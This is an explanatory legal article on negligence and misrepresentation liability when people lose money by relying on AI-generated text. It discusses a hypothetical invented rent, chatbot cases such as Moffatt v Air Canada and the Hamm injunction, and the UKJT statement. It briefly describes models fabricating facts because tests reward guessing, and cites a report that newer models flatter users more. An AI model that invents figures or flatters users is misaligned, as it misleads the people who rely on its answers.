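# Civil liability for financial loss caused by AI-generated content: negligence, misrepresentation and the role of disclosure

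## Financial loss from false text: the basic law

Civil liability for AI-generated content is the part of private law that applies when someone loses money by relying on false machine-generated text. The person who lost the money (the claimant) sues a person or firm (the defendant) for compensation (damages). Machine-generated text is text that an AI model wholly or mainly produced, even if a person edited it afterwards. Much of the legal difficulty arises because the reader often does not know that a machine wrote the text.

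Few such claims have reached judgment. *AI liability clarified?* (Legal IT Insider, 2026) reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in July 2026 that few cases about AI harm had yet come to court. Lawyers therefore reason mostly from older cases about careless valuers, accountants and company directors.

### A building and an invented rent

Suppose a buyer is considering a commercial building. A memorandum "by our research team" gives the annual rent as £140,000. Investors price such buildings by their yield, the annual rent divided by the price. This buyer wants a yield of 7%, so pays £2.0m (£140,000 ÷ 0.07). But an AI model wrote the memorandum and invented the figure, and no team had done any research. The real rent is £119,000, which makes the building worth £1.7m at the same yield. The market then falls, and the buyer sells for £1.5m.

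Leaving aside rent received and the costs of buying and selling, the buyer has lost £500,000. The false rent figure caused £300,000 of that loss, and the buyer was worse off by this amount from the day of the purchase. The other £200,000 came from the fall in the market, and courts do not automatically hold whoever misstated the rent liable for it.

A lot depends on who issued the memorandum (gave it to the buyer or published it). In version A, the seller issued it. In version B, a consultancy the buyer had hired did. In version C, the buyer found it on a free website.

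### Contract and tort

A contract creates obligations that the parties agree to. A tort, such as negligence, deceit or defamation, is a civil wrong that does not depend on an agreement.

The consultancy in version B has a contract with the buyer. Under English statute, that contract includes a promise to use reasonable care and skill, even if it isn't written down, so the buyer does not have to argue that the consultancy owed a duty of care. The buyer can also sue in tort on the same facts, and sometimes does because the time limits differ.

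Version A also involves a contract, but it is for the sale of a building. If the seller promised in it that the rent was £140,000, the buyer can sue on that promise, however careful the seller was. Sellers with good solicitors tend not to make that promise. Without it, the buyer would argue that the memorandum was a misrepresentation, a false statement that led the buyer to enter the contract.

The buyer in version C has paid the website nothing and probably has no contract with it. The website's terms of use might amount to a contract, but the website's lawyers drafted them, so they are more likely to help the website. The buyer would therefore probably have to sue in tort.

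### Why courts are wary of purely financial loss

In all of these versions, the buyer's loss is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. Courts in England and the United States allow recovery for it in negligence much less readily than for personal injury or property damage.

In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1972, workmen had carelessly cut the power cable to a factory, and the metal in its furnace spoiled. The factory's owner recovered the value of the spoiled metal and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the further melts it could not run while the power was off. That loss was just as foreseeable and came from the same carelessness, but it did not follow from damage to anything the owner owned.

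The best-known reason for the restriction comes from Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a case about accountants who had certified a false balance sheet, he warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A careless driver can hit only a limited number of people, but a false statement can reach any number of readers, even years later, and each of them may stake any sum on it. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, observes that English courts remain very reluctant to find a duty of care towards an indeterminate class. Machine-written text, if anything, strengthens the concern, because a website can now cheaply publish a memorandum on every building in a city.

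Judges and scholars also argue that people who want accurate financial information can pay for it and bargain over who bears the risk of error, and that tort liability would upset those bargains. They add that financial loss is often a transfer. A warehouse fire destroys something of value, but the £300,000 that the buyer overpaid went to the seller. A claim looks especially odd in version C, because the buyer would be asking a website that gained nothing to cover money that the seller keeps.

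These reasons are weak when the speaker knows who will rely on the statement and for what deal. There is then only one possible claimant, and the amount at stake is roughly the price. The courts therefore made an exception for negligent misstatement (American lawyers say "negligent misrepresentation"), which is a false statement made without reasonable care to someone to whom the speaker owed care, and who relied on it. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* lists negligent valuations and legal advice among the classic examples, and auditors sued by would-be buyers of a company as an established case of no duty. The hardest question in version C is how a court decides whether a reader was owed a duty.

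### Innocent, negligent and fraudulent falsehoods

What a claimant can recover for a false statement depends heavily on its maker's state of mind and conduct.

An innocent misstatement is one that its maker believed on reasonable grounds. Suppose the seller in version A checked the model's figure against the managing agent's rent schedule, and the agent had made the same mistake. The buyer's main remedy is rescission, in which the buyer returns the building and the seller returns the price. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, an English court may award damages instead, but the Court of Appeal held in *Salt v Stratstone* (2015) that it can do so only while rescission is still possible. This buyer has already resold the building and cannot return it, so an innocent seller would keep the money. The buyer could not recover from the consultancy or the website for an innocent error either, unless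 one of them had promised that the figure was right.

The statement is negligent if its maker believed it but had not taken reasonable care, for instance because the lease was in the seller's own files and nobody opened it. The buyer can then claim damages. The 1967 Act makes a claim against a seller considerably easier, because once the buyer has shown that a false statement led to the contract, the seller has to prove reasonable grounds for believing the statement. The Act applies only between the parties to the contract, so in versions B and C the buyer has to prove the lack of care.

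The House of Lords settled the meaning of fraud, or deceit, in English law in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. They honestly thought the consent was a formality, and they won. Deceit requires a false statement that its maker intended others to act on, and that the maker knew to be false, did not believe, or made recklessly, not caring whether it was true. Even gross carelessness is not deceit if the belief was honest. This test is hard to apply to someone who sends out a machine-written memorandum unread, since that person may have no belief about what it says. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, by Slaughter and May, lists recklessness as to truth as one way a person might be liable in deceit for what an AI system produced.

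The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. A civil claimant has to show that the facts alleged are more likely than not to be true, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and Americans a preponderance of the evidence. A judge who thinks it 60% likely that the lease was in the seller's files treats it as having been there, and does not reduce the damages because of the remaining doubt. In England the same standard applies to fraud, although judges look for convincing evidence before they find that somebody lied. Many American states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, which is one reason claimants there often plead negligence as well.

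### What the claimant must prove

A buyer who sues for negligent misstatement has to establish all of the following:

1. a false statement that the court can attribute to the defendant;
2. a duty of care, meaning that the defendant owed this particular reader reasonable care over the statement's accuracy;
3. lack of care, judged by what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done;
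4. reliance, meaning that the buyer acted on the statement and that it was reasonable to do so;
5. causation, meaning that the statement made a difference to what the buyer did and that the loss followed from it;
6. loss of a kind and amount that the defendant should have to make good.

Machine authorship is not on the list, so the buyer need not prove that an AI model wrote the memorandum, and proving it would not be enough to win. It matters because it affects the other items: whether the words were the defendant's at all, what checking was reasonable, and whether a sensible buyer who knew that an AI model wrote them would still have relied on them and paid £2.0m.

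### Why a language model would invent a rent

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of whatever comes before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) identifies this as the most basic cause of error, because the training target is a plausible continuation rather than a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday or the rent of one particular building, which a model can't work out from other examples as it can with spelling. It proves that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts will be, roughly speaking, at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear only once, at least a fifth of the model's answers about birthdays should be wrong, even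 if all the training text was true. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers compete on discourage this. When a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

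The rent in the example is close to a worst case for fabrication. The figure may appear only in a single lease that was never online, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies finding that the rarer a subject is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it. A property memorandum also has to state a rent, and £140,000 is a plausible figure.

How often this still happens depends on the task. On *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult set of 950 multi-turn conversations in law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of about 30% even with web search. Newer models have since replaced both. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian press report of November 2026, Gubailovsky writes that two Stanford researchers reran the tests from 50 well-known papers on twenty models, the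 latest from late 2026, and found that the newest almost never invent references. Other errors have lasted longer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current. A rent figure from before the last rent review would mislead the buyer as much as an invented one.

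### The UKJT statement

For now, lawyers can only make informed predictions about how an English court would handle the memorandum. The fullest prediction is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, some 130 pages long, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group within LawtechUK, an initiative to promote legal technology. Vos chairs the taskforce and the Ministry of Justice supports it, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court explain in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Six barristers wrote the statement: Matthew Lavy KC, who led the drafting, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. LawtechUK lists eight outside experts whom they consulted. A public consultation on a draft ran from 14 January to 13 February 2026.

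The drafters' main conclusion is that existing English law can deal with AI harm, mostly through contract and, where there is no contract, through negligence. They confined themselves to unintended harm, though they also discuss deceit. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, lists what they left out: the economic torts (such as conspiracy, or inducing someone to break a contract), competition law, intellectual property, data protection, the use of AI by public authorities, and the formation of contracts by AI. These omissions hardly affect the buyer of the building. A more important limit is that the discussion of false statements centres on chatbots, whose users generally know that a machine is answering. The reasoning applies only by analogy to a memorandum that bears a research team's name.

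The statement does not bind any court, because it is neither legislation nor a judgment. Its drafters warn that nobody should rely on it for any particular set of facts (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026). But English judges have followed the taskforce before, as in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), where the High Court adopted its reasoning that cryptoassets such as bitcoin are property. Mishcon de Reya expect the new statement to be persuasive too (*AI and liability*, 2026), which seems right given who chairs the taskforce.

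There is more disagreement about whether existing law is enough than the law firms' summaries suggest. Whittaker, who calls the statement authoritative, sat on its expert group. Two months after the statement appeared, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a much gloomier view. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. The committee was concerned more with discrimination and privacy than with property deals, but it also complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that use their models. The consultancy in version B may well be one of those firms.

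## Who is responsible for a statement that a machine wrote

A buyer who sues over the invented rent has to show that the £140,000 figure was the defendant's statement, a requirement lawyers call attribution. Before language models, this was rarely disputed, because an employee would have typed the figure and the firm would have sent it out. Here nobody typed the figure, and perhaps nobody at the firm read it, so the defendant might argue that the statement was the software's and not the firm's.

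Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have each held a company responsible for a chatbot's false answers.

### Legal personality and vicarious liability

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and to sue and be sued. Human beings and companies have it. An AI system does not have it in English law, so the buyer must find a person or a company to sue.

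An employer is vicariously liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But this requires another legal person who is liable, as Mishcon de Reya explain, and an AI tool is not a legal person, so an employer is not vicariously liable for the tool itself. It can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Oddly, this means that a firm could be liable for an employee's mistake but not for the same mistake made by a model. Suppose a junior researcher carelessly copies the rent from the wrong lease. The firm is liable, however well it trained and supervised its staff. If a model makes the same mistake, there is no careless researcher, so the buyer has to find carelessness elsewhere, perhaps in the choice of model or the failure to check its output. According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT takes this approach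 and suggests that courts should look at the careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, and not at the output itself. On that view, a firm that took every reasonable precaution would not be negligent. I doubt the difference will often matter for something as easy to check as a rent, but it could matter for subtler mistakes.

American law may develop differently. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend *respondeat superior* (the American term for an employer's liability for its employees) to AI agents acting for their designers or users. That would close the gap, but courts would then need a standard for deciding whether a model, rather than a person, had been careless.

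English law also recognises some "non-delegable" duties, which a defendant cannot discharge by handing the task to someone else. In one of the UKJT's examples, a National Health Service trust uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer (A&O Shearman). The UKJT's examples concern the safety of patients and employees, so these duties are unlikely to help someone who overpaid for a building.

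### Holding out, adoption and publication

The buyer therefore needs a reason to treat the machine's words as the firm's own. In the UKJT's analysis, a claim for negligent misstatement generally requires that a legal person made or adopted the statement, or that someone or something made it on that person's behalf. Attribution is not automatic; a court in Hangzhou, China, for instance, held that a chatbot's promise did not bind its provider.

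One basis for making a firm responsible is holding out, which means presenting the system as speaking with the firm's authority. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website may be implying that it has authorised the information there. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's answers as the firm's statements. The firm need not have approved the particular answer, because its responsibility comes from how it presented the chatbot to the public.

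According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*, a summary of the January 2026 draft, the drafters thought attribution more likely if the tool's outputs were predetermined, as with a menu of scripted replies, or if the firm presented the chatbot as its authorised representative. They accepted that presenting it this way might also support attribution when the system composes its own answers, but wondered whether the firm might be better compared to someone who passes on information from another source. A person who forwards a surveyor's report does not usually vouch for every figure in it, and a firm that openly passes text on as AI output could make a similar argument.

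That argument fails if the firm has adopted the text, which means taking words from elsewhere and treating them as its own. If a director reads the memorandum and then writes to the buyer, "As you will see, the rent is £140,000", the director has adopted the figure, and its origin no longer matters for attribution.

The firm can also publish the text under its own name, so that the buyer sees a document rather than a chatbot. The analogy with the UKJT's chatbots then helps the buyer. A firm has some room to argue that it never vouched for an answer from a chatbot that is visibly a machine, but almost none when it issues a memorandum "by our research team". Concealing the use of AI therefore makes it easier for the claimant to attribute the statement to the firm.

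The drafters think a court is unlikely to regard the company that built the model as making statements to a chatbot's users. They expect attention to fall on the business that deployed the chatbot.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy excluded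 applications after travel.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. The airline did not pay, but a representative later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to be that the chatbot was, in his words, a "separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been an agent or a servant, since companies are generally liable for what their agents and servants say in the course of their work. Rivers held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether information came from a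 chatbot or a static page.

He then found each element of negligent misrepresentation:

- **Duty of care:** Air Canada owed one because of its commercial relationship with Moffatt, as a service provider dealing with a consumer.
- **False or misleading statement:** the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's actual policy.
- **Lack of care:** the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
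- **Reasonable reliance:** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- **Resulting loss:** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute without the reduced fare.

Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but it never produced them, so that defence failed too.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. He made two errors in adding up the fares and taxes he listed, which left the award C$20 too low. The damages were the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, which is close to what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true. Tort damages normally aim instead to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the statement, and Rivers had accepted that Moffatt would not have flown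 without it.

The decision is weak authority for a claim about a £2m building. The tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Alexander Holburn explains in *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on the documents.

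It is also unclear whether the case involved a language model. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have delivered an answer that an employee had written in advance. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If the chatbot was itself pre-programmed, the decision went only slightly beyond that law.

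### The Hamm injunction

The German case dealt more directly with a system that made up its answers. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website answered a question by describing both men as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered to book an appointment. Neither had completed the specialist training. Two other answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

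The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent the company a warning letter and sued when the company would not sign an undertaking. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on 12 May 2026, and the association has published the decision.

The association sought an injunction, not damages, under Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, which prohibits misleading statements about a business's qualifications if they could influence a consumer's decision. No patient claimed to have lost money. The court ordered the company to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter and not to repeat the three descriptions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. Unlike the buyer of the building, the association did not have to prove carelessness, because this kind of injunction does not require fault.

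Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, using statistical probabilities, so no human decided any particular answer. It added that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on text from Aesthetify's website, where the company had never called its directors specialists.

The judges held that the answers were the company's own conduct, because a business can act through technical means. They relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about an online service that generated contracts from users' responses without a person being involved in each case. They acknowledged that the earlier case might differ because the contract generator used passages that people had written in advance. But Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could limit its answers. After the warning letter, it instructed the chatbot to respond neutrally to questions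 containing the German word for a specialist doctor and added a filter that suppressed the word, after which the false answers stopped.

I find this evidence of control less convincing than the court did. A company can block a falsehood that someone has pointed out much more easily than one that nobody has thought of, and no keyword filter would stop a model from inventing the rents of particular buildings.

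The court's alternative reasoning is more useful to the buyer. The judges said the company would have lost even if its liability had depended on a duty to take precautions. Patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications, the company should have realised the chatbot might hallucinate an answer, and prevention was easy. Much the same is true of the rent in a property memorandum, one of the first figures an investor looks for. The judges left open whether a company would be responsible for a false answer a user had provoked with a leading question.

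They also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check the answers. They said many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They cited no research for this claim, and it may become less true as people get used to chatbots.

The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

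In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), DLA Piper treats the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will hold companies to the same standards for chatbots as for static content. That seems right about attribution, but neither decision offers much guidance on when a company owes a duty of care to a stranger who loses a large sum.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

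In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46 and, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, took effect on 1 January 2026.

No court had tested this defence, so the legislative staff analysis *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) called the bill "largely preemptive". TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability (liability without fault) by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text mostly answers that objection because a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (other people's share of the blame). A consultancy in California could therefore argue that its software supplier was partly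 at fault, or that the buyer would have paid £2.0m anyway.

According to the staff analysis, the bill was meant to rule out the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably, yet the section expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A defendant may not plead that the model acted on its own, but might still plead that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The Californian courts will have to decide how different those two arguments are.

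Even on its widest reading, the section only removes a defence. A plaintiff suing for misrepresentation must still establish that the machine's statement was the defendant's, along with the other elements of the claim.

### The seller, the consultancy and the website

The seller in version A is unlikely to avoid responsibility for the statement about the rent. The seller gave the buyer the memorandum in order to sell the building, and presented it as the work of its own research team. The result would usually be the same if the seller's estate agent had generated the memorandum, because English law generally treats statements an agent makes within its authority as the principal's own. Unlike the model, the estate agent is a legal person who can act for the seller in this way.

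In version B, attribution matters less because the buyer can sue on the contract for the consultancy's failure to do any research, and that claim does not depend on whose statement the £140,000 was. If the buyer also sues in tort, the consultancy will find it hard to deny that the statement was its own, because it supplied the memorandum as its own work.

In version C, the website claimed that its own team had written the memorandum, so a court would probably attribute the figure to the website as well. The buyer paid nothing, but that does not change whose statement it was and is more relevant to whether the website owed the buyer a duty of care.

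Small changes to version C could alter the answer. If the website merely hosted memoranda that other firms had uploaded, the natural defendant would be the firm that uploaded this one. The Hamm judges similarly distinguished a company's own statements from those of third parties who trade on its online marketplace. If the buyer had instead got the figure by typing the building's address into a general-purpose chatbot, the UKJT's analysis suggests that the chatbot's developer probably would not count as having made the statement.

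### An employee who pastes in AI text

Suppose the consultancy in version B has banned its staff from using AI. An analyst who is late with the memorandum pastes a chatbot's text into it anyway and sends it to the buyer under the firm's name. The partners find out when the buyer's solicitors write to them.

Their ignorance is unlikely to help. The analyst had authority to send memoranda to clients, so this one was the firm's statement, just as it would have been if the analyst had copied the rent from the wrong lease. The ban probably makes no difference either. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but one driver did and caused an accident. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, though in a way it had forbidden.

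The buyer could also rely on vicarious liability, but this is less certain for a careless statement because the analyst must have personally committed a tort. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a company director was not liable for the company's negligent advice because he had not personally accepted responsibility to the claimants. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable for a negligent house valuation. It is simpler for the buyer to treat the memorandum as the consultancy's own statement, which avoids the question of whether the analyst is personally liable.

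The answer changes if the employee acted outside the job. If a receptionist with no role in research generated a memorandum at home and sold it privately to the buyer, the consultancy would not be responsible unless it had led the buyer to believe that the receptionist spoke for it.

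## When a reader who loses only money is owed care

A defendant who carelessly made a false statement is liable in negligence only if it owed the claimant a duty of care. English law has no general duty to avoid careless statements, as HSF Kramer point out, so the buyer must show a specific reason why the seller, the consultancy or the website owed them one. Most strangers who lose money by relying on something they have read cannot show this.

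### Hedley Byrne v Heller

In *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951), a company's accountants showed its accounts to an investor, knowing he was considering investing. The accounts were misleading and he lost his money. Skrine's *Mind Your Words* recounts that the Court of Appeal rejected his claim by two to one because he had neither a contract nor a fiduciary relationship with the accountants (a relationship of special trust, like a trustee's with a beneficiary). Lord Justice Denning, dissenting, would have awarded the investor his original £2,000, because the accountants knew the accounts were for his decision whether to invest, but not the £200 he added after two months with the company.

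The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed with Denning in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). According to isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, an advertising agency had placed orders for a customer on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. It asked its bank to find out whether the customer was financially sound, and the bank asked the customer's own bankers, Heller. Heller replied favourably but "without responsibility". The customer failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

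Those two words protected Heller, so the agency lost. But the judges said that without them a bank could owe a duty to someone who had no contract with it and had paid it nothing. Lord Reid explained that a person who realises someone is trusting their skill can choose to stay silent, answer while disclaiming responsibility, or simply answer. Anyone who simply answers has accepted a responsibility to be careful. Lawyers call this an assumption of responsibility. The test is objective, so a firm cannot avoid responsibility by proving that it privately intended to accept none.

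### Caparo v Dickman

*Hedley Byrne* left open how far the duty extends when a statement reaches people who never asked for it. The leading answer is the House of Lords' decision in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). As Lord Bridge described the facts, Caparo began buying shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, after their price had fallen from 143p to 63p in about three months. Fidelity then sent its shareholders accounts showing a pre-tax profit of about £1.3m, and Caparo bought more shares and took over the company. It later sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence, alleging that the accounts should have shown a loss of over £400,000.

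The courts decided the question of duty first, on assumed facts, so no court had found the auditors careless. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the auditors owed Caparo a duty as an existing shareholder but not as a potential investor. The House of Lords held that they owed it no duty in either capacity. Auditors report so that the shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not so that individual shareholders can decide whether to buy more shares.

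The auditors accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that Caparo's loss was foreseeable. That was not enough. A claimant also needs "proximity" to the defendant, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. Lord Bridge admitted that these terms were "little more than convenient labels", and preferred to reason from earlier cases. In the speech that Go Legal's *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (2023) reproduces, he concluded that the defendant must have known three things:

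- the statement would reach the claimant, individually or as a member of an identifiable class;
- it would do so in connection with a particular transaction or kind of transaction;
- the claimant would be very likely to rely on it in deciding whether to go ahead.

*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) met all of these conditions. A building society hired a surveyor to value a house and showed the report to the buyer, who had paid the surveyor's fee. The surveyor owed the buyer a duty of care even though the building society was the client.

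Lord Bridge thought the position was entirely different when someone puts a statement into general circulation and strangers use it for their own purposes. He repeated Cardozo's warning about indeterminate liability and added that a duty to everyone would give the whole world "a quite unwarranted entitlement" to the benefit of an expert's knowledge.

### The six questions in MBS v Grant Thornton

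*Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021) was about an auditor's advice to its own client. The parties agreed that a duty existed but disputed which losses it covered. The society, a small mutual lender, held interest-rate swaps, contracts that protected it against changes in interest rates but whose market value rose and fell sharply. In 2006 Grant Thornton wrongly advised that the society could use an accounting method that kept those swings out of its results. When the error came to light in 2013, the society no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and it paid more than £32m to get out of the swaps.

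The Supreme Court held Grant Thornton liable for the cost of leaving the swaps. As Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* explains, the scope of an adviser's duty depends on the purpose of the advice, judged objectively. The society had wanted to know whether it could hold the swaps within its capital limits, and it lost money because it could not. The majority also set out six questions for all negligence claims, which Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows criticised, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Scope of duty revisited* (2021). In simplified form they are:

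1. Does the law of negligence give a remedy for this kind of harm?
2. Against which risks of harm did the defendant have a duty to take care?
3. Did the defendant fail in that duty?
4. Did the failure in fact cause the loss?
5. Is this part of the loss closely enough connected with the subject of the duty?
6. Does anything else rule it out, such as remoteness or the claimant's failure to avoid it?

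Wong, in the *Counsel* article on chatbots, treats these questions as the test of whether a duty exists in a new situation, and expects the second to be the hardest. That relies on them heavily. The second question covers duty, and the answer could be that the defendant owed none, but the Supreme Court was dealing with a paying client. A stranger still has to establish a duty under *Hedley Byrne* and *Caparo*. The 2021 decision helps the buyer more when the court considers the memorandum's purpose. If the seller or the consultancy supplied it to help an investor decide what to pay, overpaying is the risk that careful work should have prevented.

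### Ultramares and the American rule

Cardozo gave his warning in a case where the lender, Ultramares, had a sympathetic claim. Touche, Niven & Co had certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co, a rubber importer, at more than $1m. They supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders. Stern was in fact insolvent, and its books contained invented entries. Ultramares relied on the certificate when it lent Stern money, and lost the money.

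The New York Court of Appeals rejected the negligence claim in 1931, because the accountants had prepared the certificate mainly for Stern and did not know which lenders would see it, or for what loans. But it allowed a new trial on the fraud claim, reasoning that a jury might find that the accountants had certified the figures without any genuine belief in them. Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v Shepard*, Cardozo had held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans for overstating the weight. The seller had told the weighers to send that buyer a copy of the certificate, so they knew who would rely on it and for what purchase.

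Many American courts now use a rule between these two cases. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1977, applies to anyone who supplies false information in the course of business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, to guide others in their business dealings. A supplier who was careless is liable for losses from justifiable reliance, but only to a limited group:

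- the claimant must be the person, or one of a limited group, whom the supplier intended to guide, or whom the supplier knew the recipient intended to guide;
- the claimant must have relied on the information in the transaction that the supplier had in mind, or a substantially similar one.

A "limited" group can still be large. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a landowner carelessly gives a real estate board false details of some lots for its listings, which go to about 1,000 prospective buyers a month. The owner is liable to a reader who buys one of the lots, even if the owner does not know that reader's name.

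Not all states follow this rule, and New York remains stricter. In *Credit Alliance v Arthur Andersen* (1985), its highest court required conduct by the accountants that linked them to the particular claimant and showed that they understood that claimant's reliance. New Jersey, by contrast, allowed claims by any reader whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable, until its legislature narrowed the rule for accountants in 1995.

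### The German starting point

Under § 675(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who gives advice or a recommendation does not have to compensate someone who loses money by following it, unless a contract, a tort or another statutory rule makes the adviser responsible. The main tort provision, § 823(1), does not protect purely financial interests. The remaining tort provision is § 826, which covers intentional harm that offends good morals. An adviser who makes up an answer and accepts that the reader may be harmed can be liable under § 826, but an adviser who is honest but careless is not.

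German courts have used contract law to fill much of the gap. They may find an implied contract to provide information where the answer is plainly important to the person asking and the person answering is an expert or has a financial stake. They also let some contracts protect third parties. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice applied this principle to an expert who had valued a house for its seller and missed rotten roof timbers. The buyer, who had relied on the valuation, could claim against the expert even though buyer and seller had opposing interests. An English court would probably have discussed the same facts in terms of *Smith v Eric S Bush*.

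### The rules applied to the three versions

The table gives the likely answers for the memorandum, before any disclaimer.

| | A: the seller | B: the consultancy | C: the free website |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English negligence** | A duty is likely | A duty, alongside the contract | Usually no duty |
| **Restatement § 552** | A duty is likely | A duty to its own client | Usually no duty |
| **German law** | A duty arises from the negotiations | The contract governs | No liability without intent |

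In version A, the seller gave the memorandum to a known buyer for a known purchase. A duty of care can arise between parties who are still negotiating. In *Esso v Mardon* (1976), Esso's expert forecast of a petrol station's sales misled a tenant into leasing it, and Esso was liable in negligence as well as contract. The English buyer will seldom need this argument, because a claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 does not depend on a duty of care. In the United States, the contract may hinder a negligence claim, since many states restrict such claims for purely financial loss between parties who could have dealt with the risk in their contract.

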